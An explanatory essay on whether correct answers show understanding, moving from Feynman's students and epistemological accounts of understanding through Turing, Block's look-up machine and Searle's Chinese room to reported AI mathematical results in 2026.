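# Understanding and rote answering: whether a system that answers correctly understands its subject

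## What it is to understand a subject

Someone who understands a subject can do more than give correct answers about it. A student may memorize a chemistry textbook, pass the examination, and still have no idea what would happen if a reaction were missing an ingredient. Philosophers have tried since antiquity to say what such a student lacks. Plato and Aristotle prized *episteme*, which is usually translated as "knowledge", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that several scholars now prefer "understanding". Later philosophers focused mostly on knowledge, and epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, returned to understanding only at the end of the twentieth century. The question has since become a practical one as well, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and do well in examinations, and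 people who agree about the scores disagree about whether the models understand anything.

A well-known account of students who memorise comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who taught in Brazil in the early 1950s. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), he recalls teaching a class of future teachers in a building that overlooked a bay. He gave them strips of polaroid, a filter that passes only light whose electric field points in one direction, and asked how to find that direction with a single strip. Nobody could answer, even after he hinted that they should look at the light reflecting off the bay. Yet they could immediately recite Brewster's law, which says that a material completely polarises the light it reflects when the tangent of the angle of incidence equals the material's refractive index (for water, at about 53 degrees). They even knew which way the light would be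 polarised. When Feynman told them to look at the water through the polaroid and turn the strip, they were astonished. He concluded that they had never connected the phrase "a medium with an index" with water. In a speech in Rio, *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (1963), he compared the students to books with an index entry for "Brewster's Law" but none for "sun reflecting on bay".

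A person can also calculate correctly on demand and still be in much the same position as the students by the bay. At an oral entrance examination, Feynman heard a candidate explain that light passing through a sheet of transparent material comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and then work out the displacement on the spot. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if one looked at it through a book made of glass and tilted the book. The candidate replied that the image would turn through twice the angle, which is what happens with a mirror. He did not recognise that the calculation he had just done answered the question.

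Feynman also found fault with the textbook. Its only experimental results were the distances a ball had supposedly rolled down a slope after one second, two seconds and so on, with small errors that made the figures look like measurements. A student could use them to calculate the textbook value of the acceleration. But a real ball puts part of its energy into spinning and accelerates at only five-sevenths of that value, so the figures, though consistent with one another and with the formula, could not have come from rolling a ball.

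Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling these events from memory, and he does not report how many students failed or how they would have done with another day to think. His stories do show that a person can recall a law perfectly and completely fail to apply it. He did not object to memorization itself, and thought it good, though not essential, to know by heart that 7 × 8 = 56.

*Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes how a school might produce such answers. In his example, a metal plate stands beside a radiator, and the side facing away from the radiator is the warmer one. A teacher asks a pupil to explain this. The pupil has no idea, but she remembers that the teacher has lately been using the phrases "heat convection", "heat conduction" and "radiant heat", so she tries "because of heat conduction?"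 Yudkowsky calls this a password. It may earn her a gold star, but it gives her no expectations about the plate. Conduction should make the near side warmer, so anyone who took the phrase seriously would be puzzled by the plate. A pupil with an explanation could measure the temperature at a few points and predict the next reading, or hold a match to the metal and see where the heat went. Even a vague picture of something flowing would be enough if it led her to expect one result rather than another.

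Yudkowsky also argues that the pupil's words are neither true nor false, only verbal behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the example needs. A reader objected beneath the essay that everybody learns a language by copying other people's phrases, so a word that means little to a speaker at first may come to mean more. And a child who repeats after a physicist that light is made of waves can say something true without any idea of what makes it true.

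Rote answering is giving correct answers from stored answers or surface cues, such as a teacher's favourite phrases, without grasping what makes them correct. To grasp a subject is to see how its parts depend on one another, well enough to use those connections. Understanding-why is grasping why something is so, such as why a house burned down. Objectual understanding is grasping a whole subject, such as chemistry or the presidency, as a body of connected parts. A student who memorises many facts from a textbook, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, may know a great deal but have very little of either kind of understanding.

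Another term that matters for machines is "data relations", which are regularities among records, such as which words or numbers go together, rather than among the things recorded. The textbook's figures for the rolling ball had excellent data relations but no connection to any actual ball.

A language model at first learns only from relations within its data. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, often many billions. Engineers split an enormous collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is about 0.7 if *p* was one half, and 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts all the numbers to lower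 the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence that many people wrote affects the network as much as a true one that equally many wrote. Developers then train the network further, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a checker can test the answer itself, as with a sum or a computer program, the score does depend on correctness.

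### What understanding adds to correct answers

Jonathan Kvanvig, whose work did much to revive the subject, thinks understanding also depends on coherence, the degree to which claims are consistent with and support one another. According to Kelp's *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (2017), Kvanvig holds that a person's beliefs about a subject must be largely true and must support and explain one another, and that the person must see how they do so. Suppose a pupil has learnt that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water, that road crews spread salt in winter, and that the sea freezes at a lower temperature than a lake. A pupil who has only memorised these facts may not connect them, while one who understands them sees that the first explains the other two and could have guessed the fact about the sea.

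In Stephen Grimm's view, we understand structures whose parts depend on one another. To grasp a structure, a mind has to do more than agree that it exists. It has to anticipate how a change in one part will lead, or fail to lead, to changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a causal map, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which altering Z alters S, and altering S alters both R and X. A person could memorise the arrows as a picture. But Grimm calls the map "mobile" because its variables can take on different values, and someone who grasps it can work out the effects of values she has never been shown, just as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one.

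Dependence here is wider than causation. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm borrows the example of St Francis, who was a good man because he was benevolent. His goodness consisted in his benevolence and was not an effect of it. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, and this dependence isn't causal either. If dependence meant only causation, nobody could understand anything in mathematics, where nothing causes anything.

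Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control" over a fact and the reason for it. Someone who understands can, in suitable circumstances, follow another person's explanation and explain the fact in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in a similar case where the facts are somewhat different. Hills's examples are moral. A person might believe on good authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming, yet be unable to use that reason to answer a question about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

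Multiplication is a good test of the list. Suppose two pupils can both count and add. One has memorised the table up to 12 × 12 as a string of sounds, and the other can multiply. Both will answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8. The thing to understand is why it is 56, and one good reason is that seven eights are five eights plus two eights, or 40 plus 16.

Suppose a teacher asks both pupils to imagine seven rows of eight chairs and to draw a line after the fifth row. The multiplier sees that the line splits seven eights into five eights and two eights, or 40 and 16. The memoriser can check that 40 and 16 make 56, but she does not see what chairs have to do with "seven eights", which she knows only as a sound that another sound follows. If she is asked to explain the answer in her own words, she can only say that it is in the table. If she is given the reason and asked for the conclusion, such as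 how many apples there are in seven bags of eight, she knows the number she needs but does not recognise that the question calls for it, much like the students with their polaroid.

Changing a question can distinguish a pupil who can multiply from one who has only memorised the times table, provided the new answer is not in the table. Changing 7 × 8 to 7 × 9 doesn't help, because the memoriser knows both answers. Given 7 × 13, the pupil who can multiply adds 70 and 21 to get 91, while the memoriser cannot answer. Telling both pupils that 7 × 13 is 91 and asking why also distinguishes them, because only the pupil who can multiply can explain it.

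A pupil can also have some of the abilities on the list without the others. Another pupil, drilled in long multiplication on paper, might get both 7 × 13 and 4,837 × 296 right by carrying digits according to a rule she cannot explain. She handles changed cases better than most adults do in their heads, but she knows no better than the memoriser why her answers are right. She resembles the candidate with the sheet of glass. People will disagree about whether she understands multiplication a little or not at all, but Hills's list at least shows what they disagree about.

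The pupils also differ in their ability to find errors, which the list does not mention. If the table is misprinted as 7 × 8 = 54, the memoriser will keep answering 54. The multiplier will notice that seven sevens are 49 and that adding another seven makes 56. She finds the error by connecting one fact to another, which is a point in favour of Kvanvig's stress on coherence. She probably still remembers 7 × 8 rather than working it out each time, as Feynman was happy for her to do, and a quick answer from memory does not show that she lacks understanding.

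### Relations among beliefs and relations in the world

Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills all hold that a person who understands grasps connections, but they disagree about what the connections join. Jaegwon Kim drew a distinction between two views of this in a 1994 discussion of explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to understanding. Suppose a metal bar has rusted. Under the theory of explanation that Kim attributed to Carl Hempel, a person explains the rust by deriving a sentence about it from other sentences: that the air was moist, that the bar was made of a certain metal, and that this metal rusts in moist air. What she grasps is then a logical relation among her own beliefs. Kim called this view explanatory internalism. An explanatory externalist holds that she grasps a relation between the moisture and the metal, which would have held even if nobody had believed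 anything.

Coherence is a relation among the contents of beliefs, so accounts like Kvanvig's make the object of understanding internal, while Grimm's real dependence relations make it external. The difference matters in the example of the ball on the slope. A student who works through the textbook's figures, sees that each follows from the formula, and recovers the acceleration from them has thoroughly grasped a set of relations. If the object of understanding is internal, she has grasped the right kind of thing. Kvanvig would still deny that she understands rolling balls, but he would have to rely on his separate requirement that her beliefs be largely true. Whether understanding requires truth is itself disputed. Grimm can deny it more directly, because the student has grasped no relation between a ball and a slope.

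What goes on inside a mind may still matter to understanding. John Greco separates the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, from its vehicle, which is the representation through which somebody understands it. When a visitor learns the layout of Midtown Manhattan from a good map, the map is the vehicle and the streets are the object. Similarly, a driver who reads the fuel gauge forms a belief about the petrol, not the needle. One can turn a vehicle into an object, for example by studying the map's fonts and colours, but this takes a special effort and doesn't help with finding one's way. The Brazilian students seem to have made this effort unknowingly with the sentences of physics, which they studied very hard as things in their own right.

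Greco's distinction allows several positions between Kim's two. Michael Strevens holds that we first grasp how a conclusion follows from premises, and that the right sort of deduction mirrors a causal process, so we appreciate the force of the causal process by feeling the force of the deduction. Wesley Salmon thought that statistical relations matter to explanation only indirectly, as evidence of causes. Others suggest that a person can grasp causal structure without first having a representation of it, by handling things and seeing what they do, roughly as the students did when they turned the polaroid.

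Salmon's view is the most relevant to language models. Training fits a model to the statistics of text. If those statistics can serve as a vehicle for understanding the world, as a gauge does for petrol, then a model that has learnt only relations in data might still have learnt something about the world. If it has learnt only about the statistics themselves, it has not. Salmon's distinction does not settle which is the case, and the two can look the same from the outside, as a working gauge and a disconnected one can to a driver.

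### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

Peter Lipton held a simpler theory, on which understanding why something happened takes only more knowledge of the ordinary kind, namely knowledge of its causes. Duncan Pritchard challenges this theory with his best-known example. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him it was faulty wiring. The boy believes the chief, who is a reliable source, so he now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down.

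Grimm defends the simpler theory by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause, which he illustrates with arithmetic. Suppose I trust a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and somebody reliable tells me that this is a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise. I then know that the sum is necessary, but I still do not see that it could not come out differently, and accepting more statements on trust will not make me see it. Grimm thinks that knowledge of causes has the same two forms. A person can assent to the statement that the wiring caused the fire, or she can grasp how the fire depended on the wiring. Pritchard's boy has only the first kind of knowledge, so he is not a counterexample to Lipton's formula if the formula means the second.

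Grimm thinks the boy needs to grasp only a little to have some understanding. It is enough for him to see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. The chief understands more, because he knows what it was about the wiring that started the fire. Grimm compares this with chopping onions, when he understands why his eyes are watering because he knows that the onions are the cause, and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist can also name the sulphur compounds and predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. It would be odd to conclude that Grimm does not understand at all. By that standard the chemist, who has not traced the explanation down to basic physics, would not understand either, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

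Grimm also questions the example itself. If the boy only stores the chief's words to repeat them, as a parrot might, it is doubtful that he believes the claim they express. Perhaps he believes only that whatever the chief said is true. In that case he does not know the cause, and Pritchard's example is not a case of knowledge without understanding.

Pritchard's side can answer that the bar is too low. In later work he imagines a person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. We would expect her to keep asking questions until she saw how it causes them, which suggests that she does not yet have what she was after. The boy's "if the wiring had been sound" also shows little, since anybody who knows what "because" means can get that much from the chief's sentence without thinking about wires. The boy could not say whether the fire would have started with the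 electricity switched off at the mains, or whether a faulty water pipe could have caused it. Grimm is probably right that the boy and the chief stand at different points on one scale. But when people ask whether somebody understands, they usually want more than the boy can get from knowing what "because" means.

Another objection to the simpler theory concerns luck. Most epistemologists accept that a belief that is true by accident is not knowledge. Kvanvig, quoted in Grimm's *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), imagines a reader who picks up an accurate book on the Comanche dominance of the southern plains when most of the other books within reach are full of errors. Many would deny that she knows what she read, since she could so easily have picked up another book. Kvanvig says that she may still understand the subject perfectly well, because once her beliefs are true, understanding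 depends on how she fits them together. He would say the same even of a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a book into a truth.

Grimm answers with an example. A blacksmith usually heats his anvil until the chestnut on it is about to burst, then taps it with his hammer just as it bursts, so that the blow seems to shatter it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the blow does shatter the chestnut. Becky walks by that day and concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but on any other day she would have been wrong. Grimm thinks we should no more credit her with understanding than with knowledge. Pritchard takes an intermediate position. He thinks a person can gain understanding by luckily finding the one honest source among many bad ones, but not from a story that was meant to deceive and happens to be true. Experiments on how people judge such cases have given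 mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

Kelp argues against Kvanvig by comparing a biologist with the founder of a sect. The biologist studies a phenomenon carefully and arrives at true, coherent beliefs about it. The founder makes up data and a theory to suit his own interests, comes to believe them, and by coincidence ends up with exactly the same beliefs as the biologist. If degree of understanding depends only on how informative and coherent a person's beliefs are, the two understand the phenomenon equally well, which Kelp finds absurd. Kvanvig can partly answer this objection because he also requires a person's grasp to fit the evidence she has, and wishful thinking does not meet that standard. But the reader with the miraculous dyslexia does meet it, so Kvanvig has to accept the consequence in that case.

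Kelp thinks that understanding is knowledge, but that it takes more than knowing many facts. Someone could know every truth about a phenomenon, having heard each from a different witness, and never have put any two of them together. Her knowledge would be comprehensive, but she would not understand much. Kelp therefore defines the best possible understanding of something as knowledge of it that is fully comprehensive and as well connected as it can be, so that the way her beliefs rest on one another reflects what she knows about what explains and supports what. Lesser understanding is measured by how close it comes to that ideal, and how close is close enough varies with the occasion. Primary school teachers can truly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but the same claim about the same child would be false coming from a committee choosing a professor of biology.

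The abilities on Hills's list do not by themselves refute the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, argues that ordinary knowledge already involves the same kind of cognitive ability. To know that a traffic light is red, for instance, a driver must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. The remaining dispute is largely about classification. Grimm and Kelp count the grasp of connections as part of the knowledge, and Pritchard and Hills place it outside, but neither side would credit much understanding to somebody who can only repeat the chief's sentence. The disagreement about luck is harder to set aside, because it decides whether how a mind or a machine came to its beliefs can count against its understanding.

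### System, target and relation

Arguments about whether an AI system understands tend to treat all these disputes as one. In *Machine understanding* (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose that any such claim has the form "S understands T", and that whoever makes it should specify the system S, the target T, and the relation that "understands" stands for.

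The system may be a general type, such as language models as a class, or one trained model with fixed parameters. It may also be that model with access to the internet or to a person who coaches it through a problem, or the model and the person taken as a unit. Whether the system understands a subject can depend on which of these is meant. If the pupil who memorised her tables is given a pocket calculator, she will get 7 × 13 right, but it does not follow that she now understands multiplication, though someone might argue that she and the calculator together do. What the system is supposed to understand must be specified just as carefully, because a model might understand English syntax but not the meanings of English words, or falling objects in a vacuum but not falling objects in general.

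Chen and colleagues offer two core accounts of the relation. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of the target depend on one another, while on an ability-based account it consists in what the system can do. Either account can also require that the system acquired its model or ability through the right sort of history, or that it has some relevant conscious experience. Hills's list is ability-based, Kvanvig's coherence fits more naturally with the model-based account, and the argument over Becky and the chestnut concerns history.

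Their leading example has two small programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so for three seconds it gives about 44 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

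If understanding consists in performing well on that test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. If it consists in representing how distance depends on time, EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the quadratic relation and LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test is changed. Asked how far an object falls in two and a half seconds, EQUATION gives about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP gives no answer because its table has entries only for whole seconds. A system's history also matters. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they link it directly to particular objects falling through air, which might justify a narrow claim that it understands those falls, but not that it understands gravity. Two scientists who agreed about all these numbers could still contradict each other about which system understands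 better, unless each said what he meant by "understands".

A look-up table is the purest case of rote answering, and Chen and colleagues assume that an account of understanding should be able to explain what, if anything, is wrong with one. Their framework needs this constraint because they decline to choose among the accounts, and with enough freedom in specifying T, almost any device will understand something, even if only its own table. Their main safeguard is to ask whether a piece of evidence constitutes understanding or merely indicates it. A high score can constitute understanding only on an ability-based account; on a model-based account, it is evidence, sometimes weak, of what is inside the system. Even the right internal model is not always enough. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she regularly misapplied the law, few people would say that she understood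 it.

The same trained model can pass or fail as understanding its subject, depending on the target and the relation chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a model that learned from records of taxi journeys and became good at predicting routes. If the target is route prediction and the relation is performance, the model understands its subject well. But when researchers used sequences of its predictions to reconstruct the street map implicit in them, the map contained streets that could not exist. If the target is the layout of the city and the relation is having an accurate internal model, it fails. The verdict can also depend on history, even when the inner state and the behaviour are identical. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex through many conversations. Another Alex, similar in the relevant respects, would have left the program in exactly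 the same state, but it has never met her. Anyone inclined to say that the program understands only the first Alex is requiring a history with the patient as well as the right model and the right answers.

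## Whether correct answers can prove understanding

The AI therapist would give the same answers whichever Alex it had met, so no conversation with it could reveal which one it was. Most claims to understanding depend less on history than this one, and people usually settle them by asking questions. In *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed judging machines the same way. He thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think from how people ordinarily use the words, since that would take something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

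A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, sends the other two typed questions, and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, but typing "I am the woman" does her little good because the man can type it too. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later writers mostly discuss a simpler version, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

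A conversation is a better test than a written examination because the judge can choose each question based on the last answer. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Feynman asked the same kind of question about the glass book, and the candidate, who had just calculated the displacement of the light, got it wrong.

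### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even a perfect record in conversation would not make a machine intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, which is not quite the same as understanding a subject, but his argument applies to understanding too.

Block began by making Turing's test harder to fool. He argued that human judges are unreliable, citing a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. The program looked for key words and ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge might also be too strict, and mark down an intelligent machine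 for its machine-like style. Block therefore removed the judge. On the revised view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make. Block doubted that anybody could define "sensible", but he allowed his opponents to assume it.

This view survives an objection that defeats similar views about pain. An actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain, so pain can't simply be a way of behaving. But it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's machine is meant to do just that. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the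 machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The argument then has three premises:

1. If the capacity for sensible conversation is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up machine has that capacity.
3. The look-up machine has no intelligence of its own.

So the capacity to give sensible replies is not enough for intelligence. Whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies, a conclusion Block called psychologism.

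Premise 1 only restates the view under attack. Premise 2 seems true because of the way the programmers built the table, but *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour might show this if the judge asks what the time is, because the programmers finished the table before the conversation started and the machine can only guess. This is not decisive, since an intelligent person in a cell without a clock could not answer either. That person would say so, and the table could contain the same reply.

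The third premise rests on the fact that the machine searches a list. People had to decide which conversations were sensible, so Block concluded that all the intelligence is theirs and that the machine itself has the intelligence of a toaster. Anticipating the charge that this is prejudice against an unfamiliar kind of mind, he imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but process information quite differently from us. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He accepted that a mind can work in many ways, but did not think it could work by finding the right line in a list.

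The table would have to be enormous. Suppose a conversation has 100 words, which takes less than a minute to speak, and each word comes from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are then 20,000<sup>100</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>430</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if every atom could store a whole string, there would be too few atoms once the strings reached 19 words.

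That calculation overstates what the machine needs, because most of the strings are gibberish and it needs only one sensible reply to each remark. But the table must still cover gibberish from the judge, since a person would respond to that too. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, there are 20,000<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>215</sup>, things he might type, and the table needs an entry for each. Even if he typed only sensible remarks, with an average of just 40 choices for each word, there would be about as many possibilities as there are atoms in the observable universe.

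Any system that can physically exist and talk sensibly about whatever comes up must compute its answers. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers fits into a few trillion bytes but can respond to far more prompts than that, so it has to use the same stored material for many different questions. This can work only if the questions have something in common, just as a pupil who can multiply uses one method for 7 × 8 and 7 × 13.

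This reply does not rescue the view that Block attacked. The view that sensible conversation is all there is to intelligence is a claim about every conceivable case, so a conceivable machine is enough to refute it. Similarly, defining a square as a figure with four equal sides would be wrong because a rhombus also has four equal sides, even if nobody had ever drawn a rhombus. Restricting the definition of intelligence to machines small enough to build does not help either. Size matters here only because a small machine cannot work by looking everything up, so the revised definition includes a condition on how the machine works, as Block said it should.

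The reply does show that conversation can be good evidence. Chen and colleagues distinguish what constitutes understanding from what merely indicates it. With that distinction, one can agree with Block that good answers do not constitute intelligence and still conclude that a machine giving them is not using the complete table, which would not fit in a universe with 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But many other methods remain possible. Weizenbaum's program also computed its replies, with no stored conversations, and would respond to any of those 10<sup>215</sup> inputs, though a determined questioner soon discovered that it did not understand them. A pupil who does long multiplication by a rule she cannot explain also computes her answers, and they are right. Real tests are also short enough for a much smaller table to pass. The answers to ten thousand old examination questions fit on a memory stick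 and are enough to pass any examination that reuses those questions. The argument from size works only when the questioner can ask anything, and even then it shows only that the system has some method, which might be anything from a trick with key words to a grasp of the subject. A network can even start by memorising its examples and later compute the answers by a rule, without any change in its answers to those examples.

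### The Chinese room

Block objected to a machine that did too little processing, but the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no amount of processing would be enough for understanding. At the time, researchers had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When someone asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story does not say so. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

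Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out when certain others come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside think of the symbols they send in as questions about a story and the ones he returns as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still has no idea that they concern a hamburger. But he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Spelt out in full, the argument needs six premises:

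1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow, by hand, a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does.
3. That person would not understand Chinese.
4. If the person in the room does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does, and neither does the room as a whole.
5. This would be so whatever program the person followed.
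6. It would still be so if cameras and motors connected the room to the outside world.

So no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs a program.

The systems reply is that premise 4 is false. On this view, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the sheets of symbols and his notes, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know what any of the symbols mean.

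This answer is weaker than it looks. The man's ignorance shows that he can't use his Chinese in the rest of his life, for instance to order lunch. But the program in his head might give opinions about hamburgers that he does not share and report memories that he does not have. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's head now contains a second subject who does understand, and that the man doesn't notice because the two share very little. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in the second subject is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. His objection has some force, but premise 4 also needs support. The man's report that *he* understands nothing does not support it, just as the fact that no single brain cell understands Chinese does not show that no person does.

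The premise that there is no understanding in the room also seems obvious partly because readers who picture a man with a rule book are probably imagining a program much smaller than a language model, closer to Weizenbaum's. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers does about two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one per second would need more than six thousand years to produce a single token.

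Defenders of the robot reply accept that the isolated room understands nothing, but deny premise 6. They propose putting the computer inside a robot that can see hamburgers with a camera and pick them up, so that its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle objected that this concedes much of his case, because it adds a causal relation with the world to the program. He also thought the addition wouldn't work. If the man sat inside the robot, the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he passed out would move the robot's arm, but he wouldn't know about the camera or the arm. This second objection again depends on premise 4, because it shows that the man doesn't know about the hamburger, and Searle has to assume that nothing else in the robot could. His first objection is stronger, and it leads to what philosophers now call symbol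 grounding, the problem of how symbols come to be about anything.

The brain-simulator reply denies premise 5 on the grounds that the fault lies in the choice of program. Suppose the program reproduces each firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain while she hears the story and answers questions about it. If that machine does not understand the story, it is hard to see why she does. Searle responded by replacing the nerve cells with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open and shut, the water flows through the pipes in the same pattern as the signals in her brain, and the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. But a simulated addition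 gives a real sum. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the water-pipe example does not resolve that disagreement.

If Searle is right, no answer, however surprising, could prove that a computer understands, because a man following a rule book could have given the same answer without understanding it. Some of his critics pointed out that people routinely credit one another with understanding because of the answers they give. Searle replied that he was asking what we credit other people with, not how we know that they have it. That distinction is fair, but it means his argument can't help anyone tell which of two machines, if either, is merely repeating what it has read. Telling them apart requires questions that separate recall from other methods.

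### Problems that nobody had solved

A language model has read so much that recall could explain nearly any right answer it gives. Recall can't explain an answer that nobody had before, and models produced many such answers in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in May an OpenAI model resolved a geometric conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances, and that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once in October. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

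The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. Some of these zeros are the negative even integers, which cause no difficulty. Each of the others adds a finer correction to an estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½. If they do, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

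Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that an unreleased version of the model had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner, who mostly contributed messages like "keep going", told it to try again. For a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

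Claude found the new bound by combining techniques that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973 with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Montgomery's techniques for studying the zeros assumed the hypothesis, but several later papers had shown how to use them without that assumption. The proof sets up a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then applies an inequality to show that many of the directions must be positive. By a simple inequality of this type, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are positive. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was to handle the positive and negative parts together. Claude then checked 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and had other copies of itself prove it again from scratch. It also worked with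 an employee to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the proof that followed used a different approach. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released it on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length from Alpöge's note on how he and Claude found the proof. They started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every point, there are at most ten points. The method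 uses differentiation to detect repeated zeros, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a much simplified case, and he guided the work to a setting where something similar might succeed. There, the repeated zeros could be replaced by a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of a thousand. Alpöge thought this one line would make his fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

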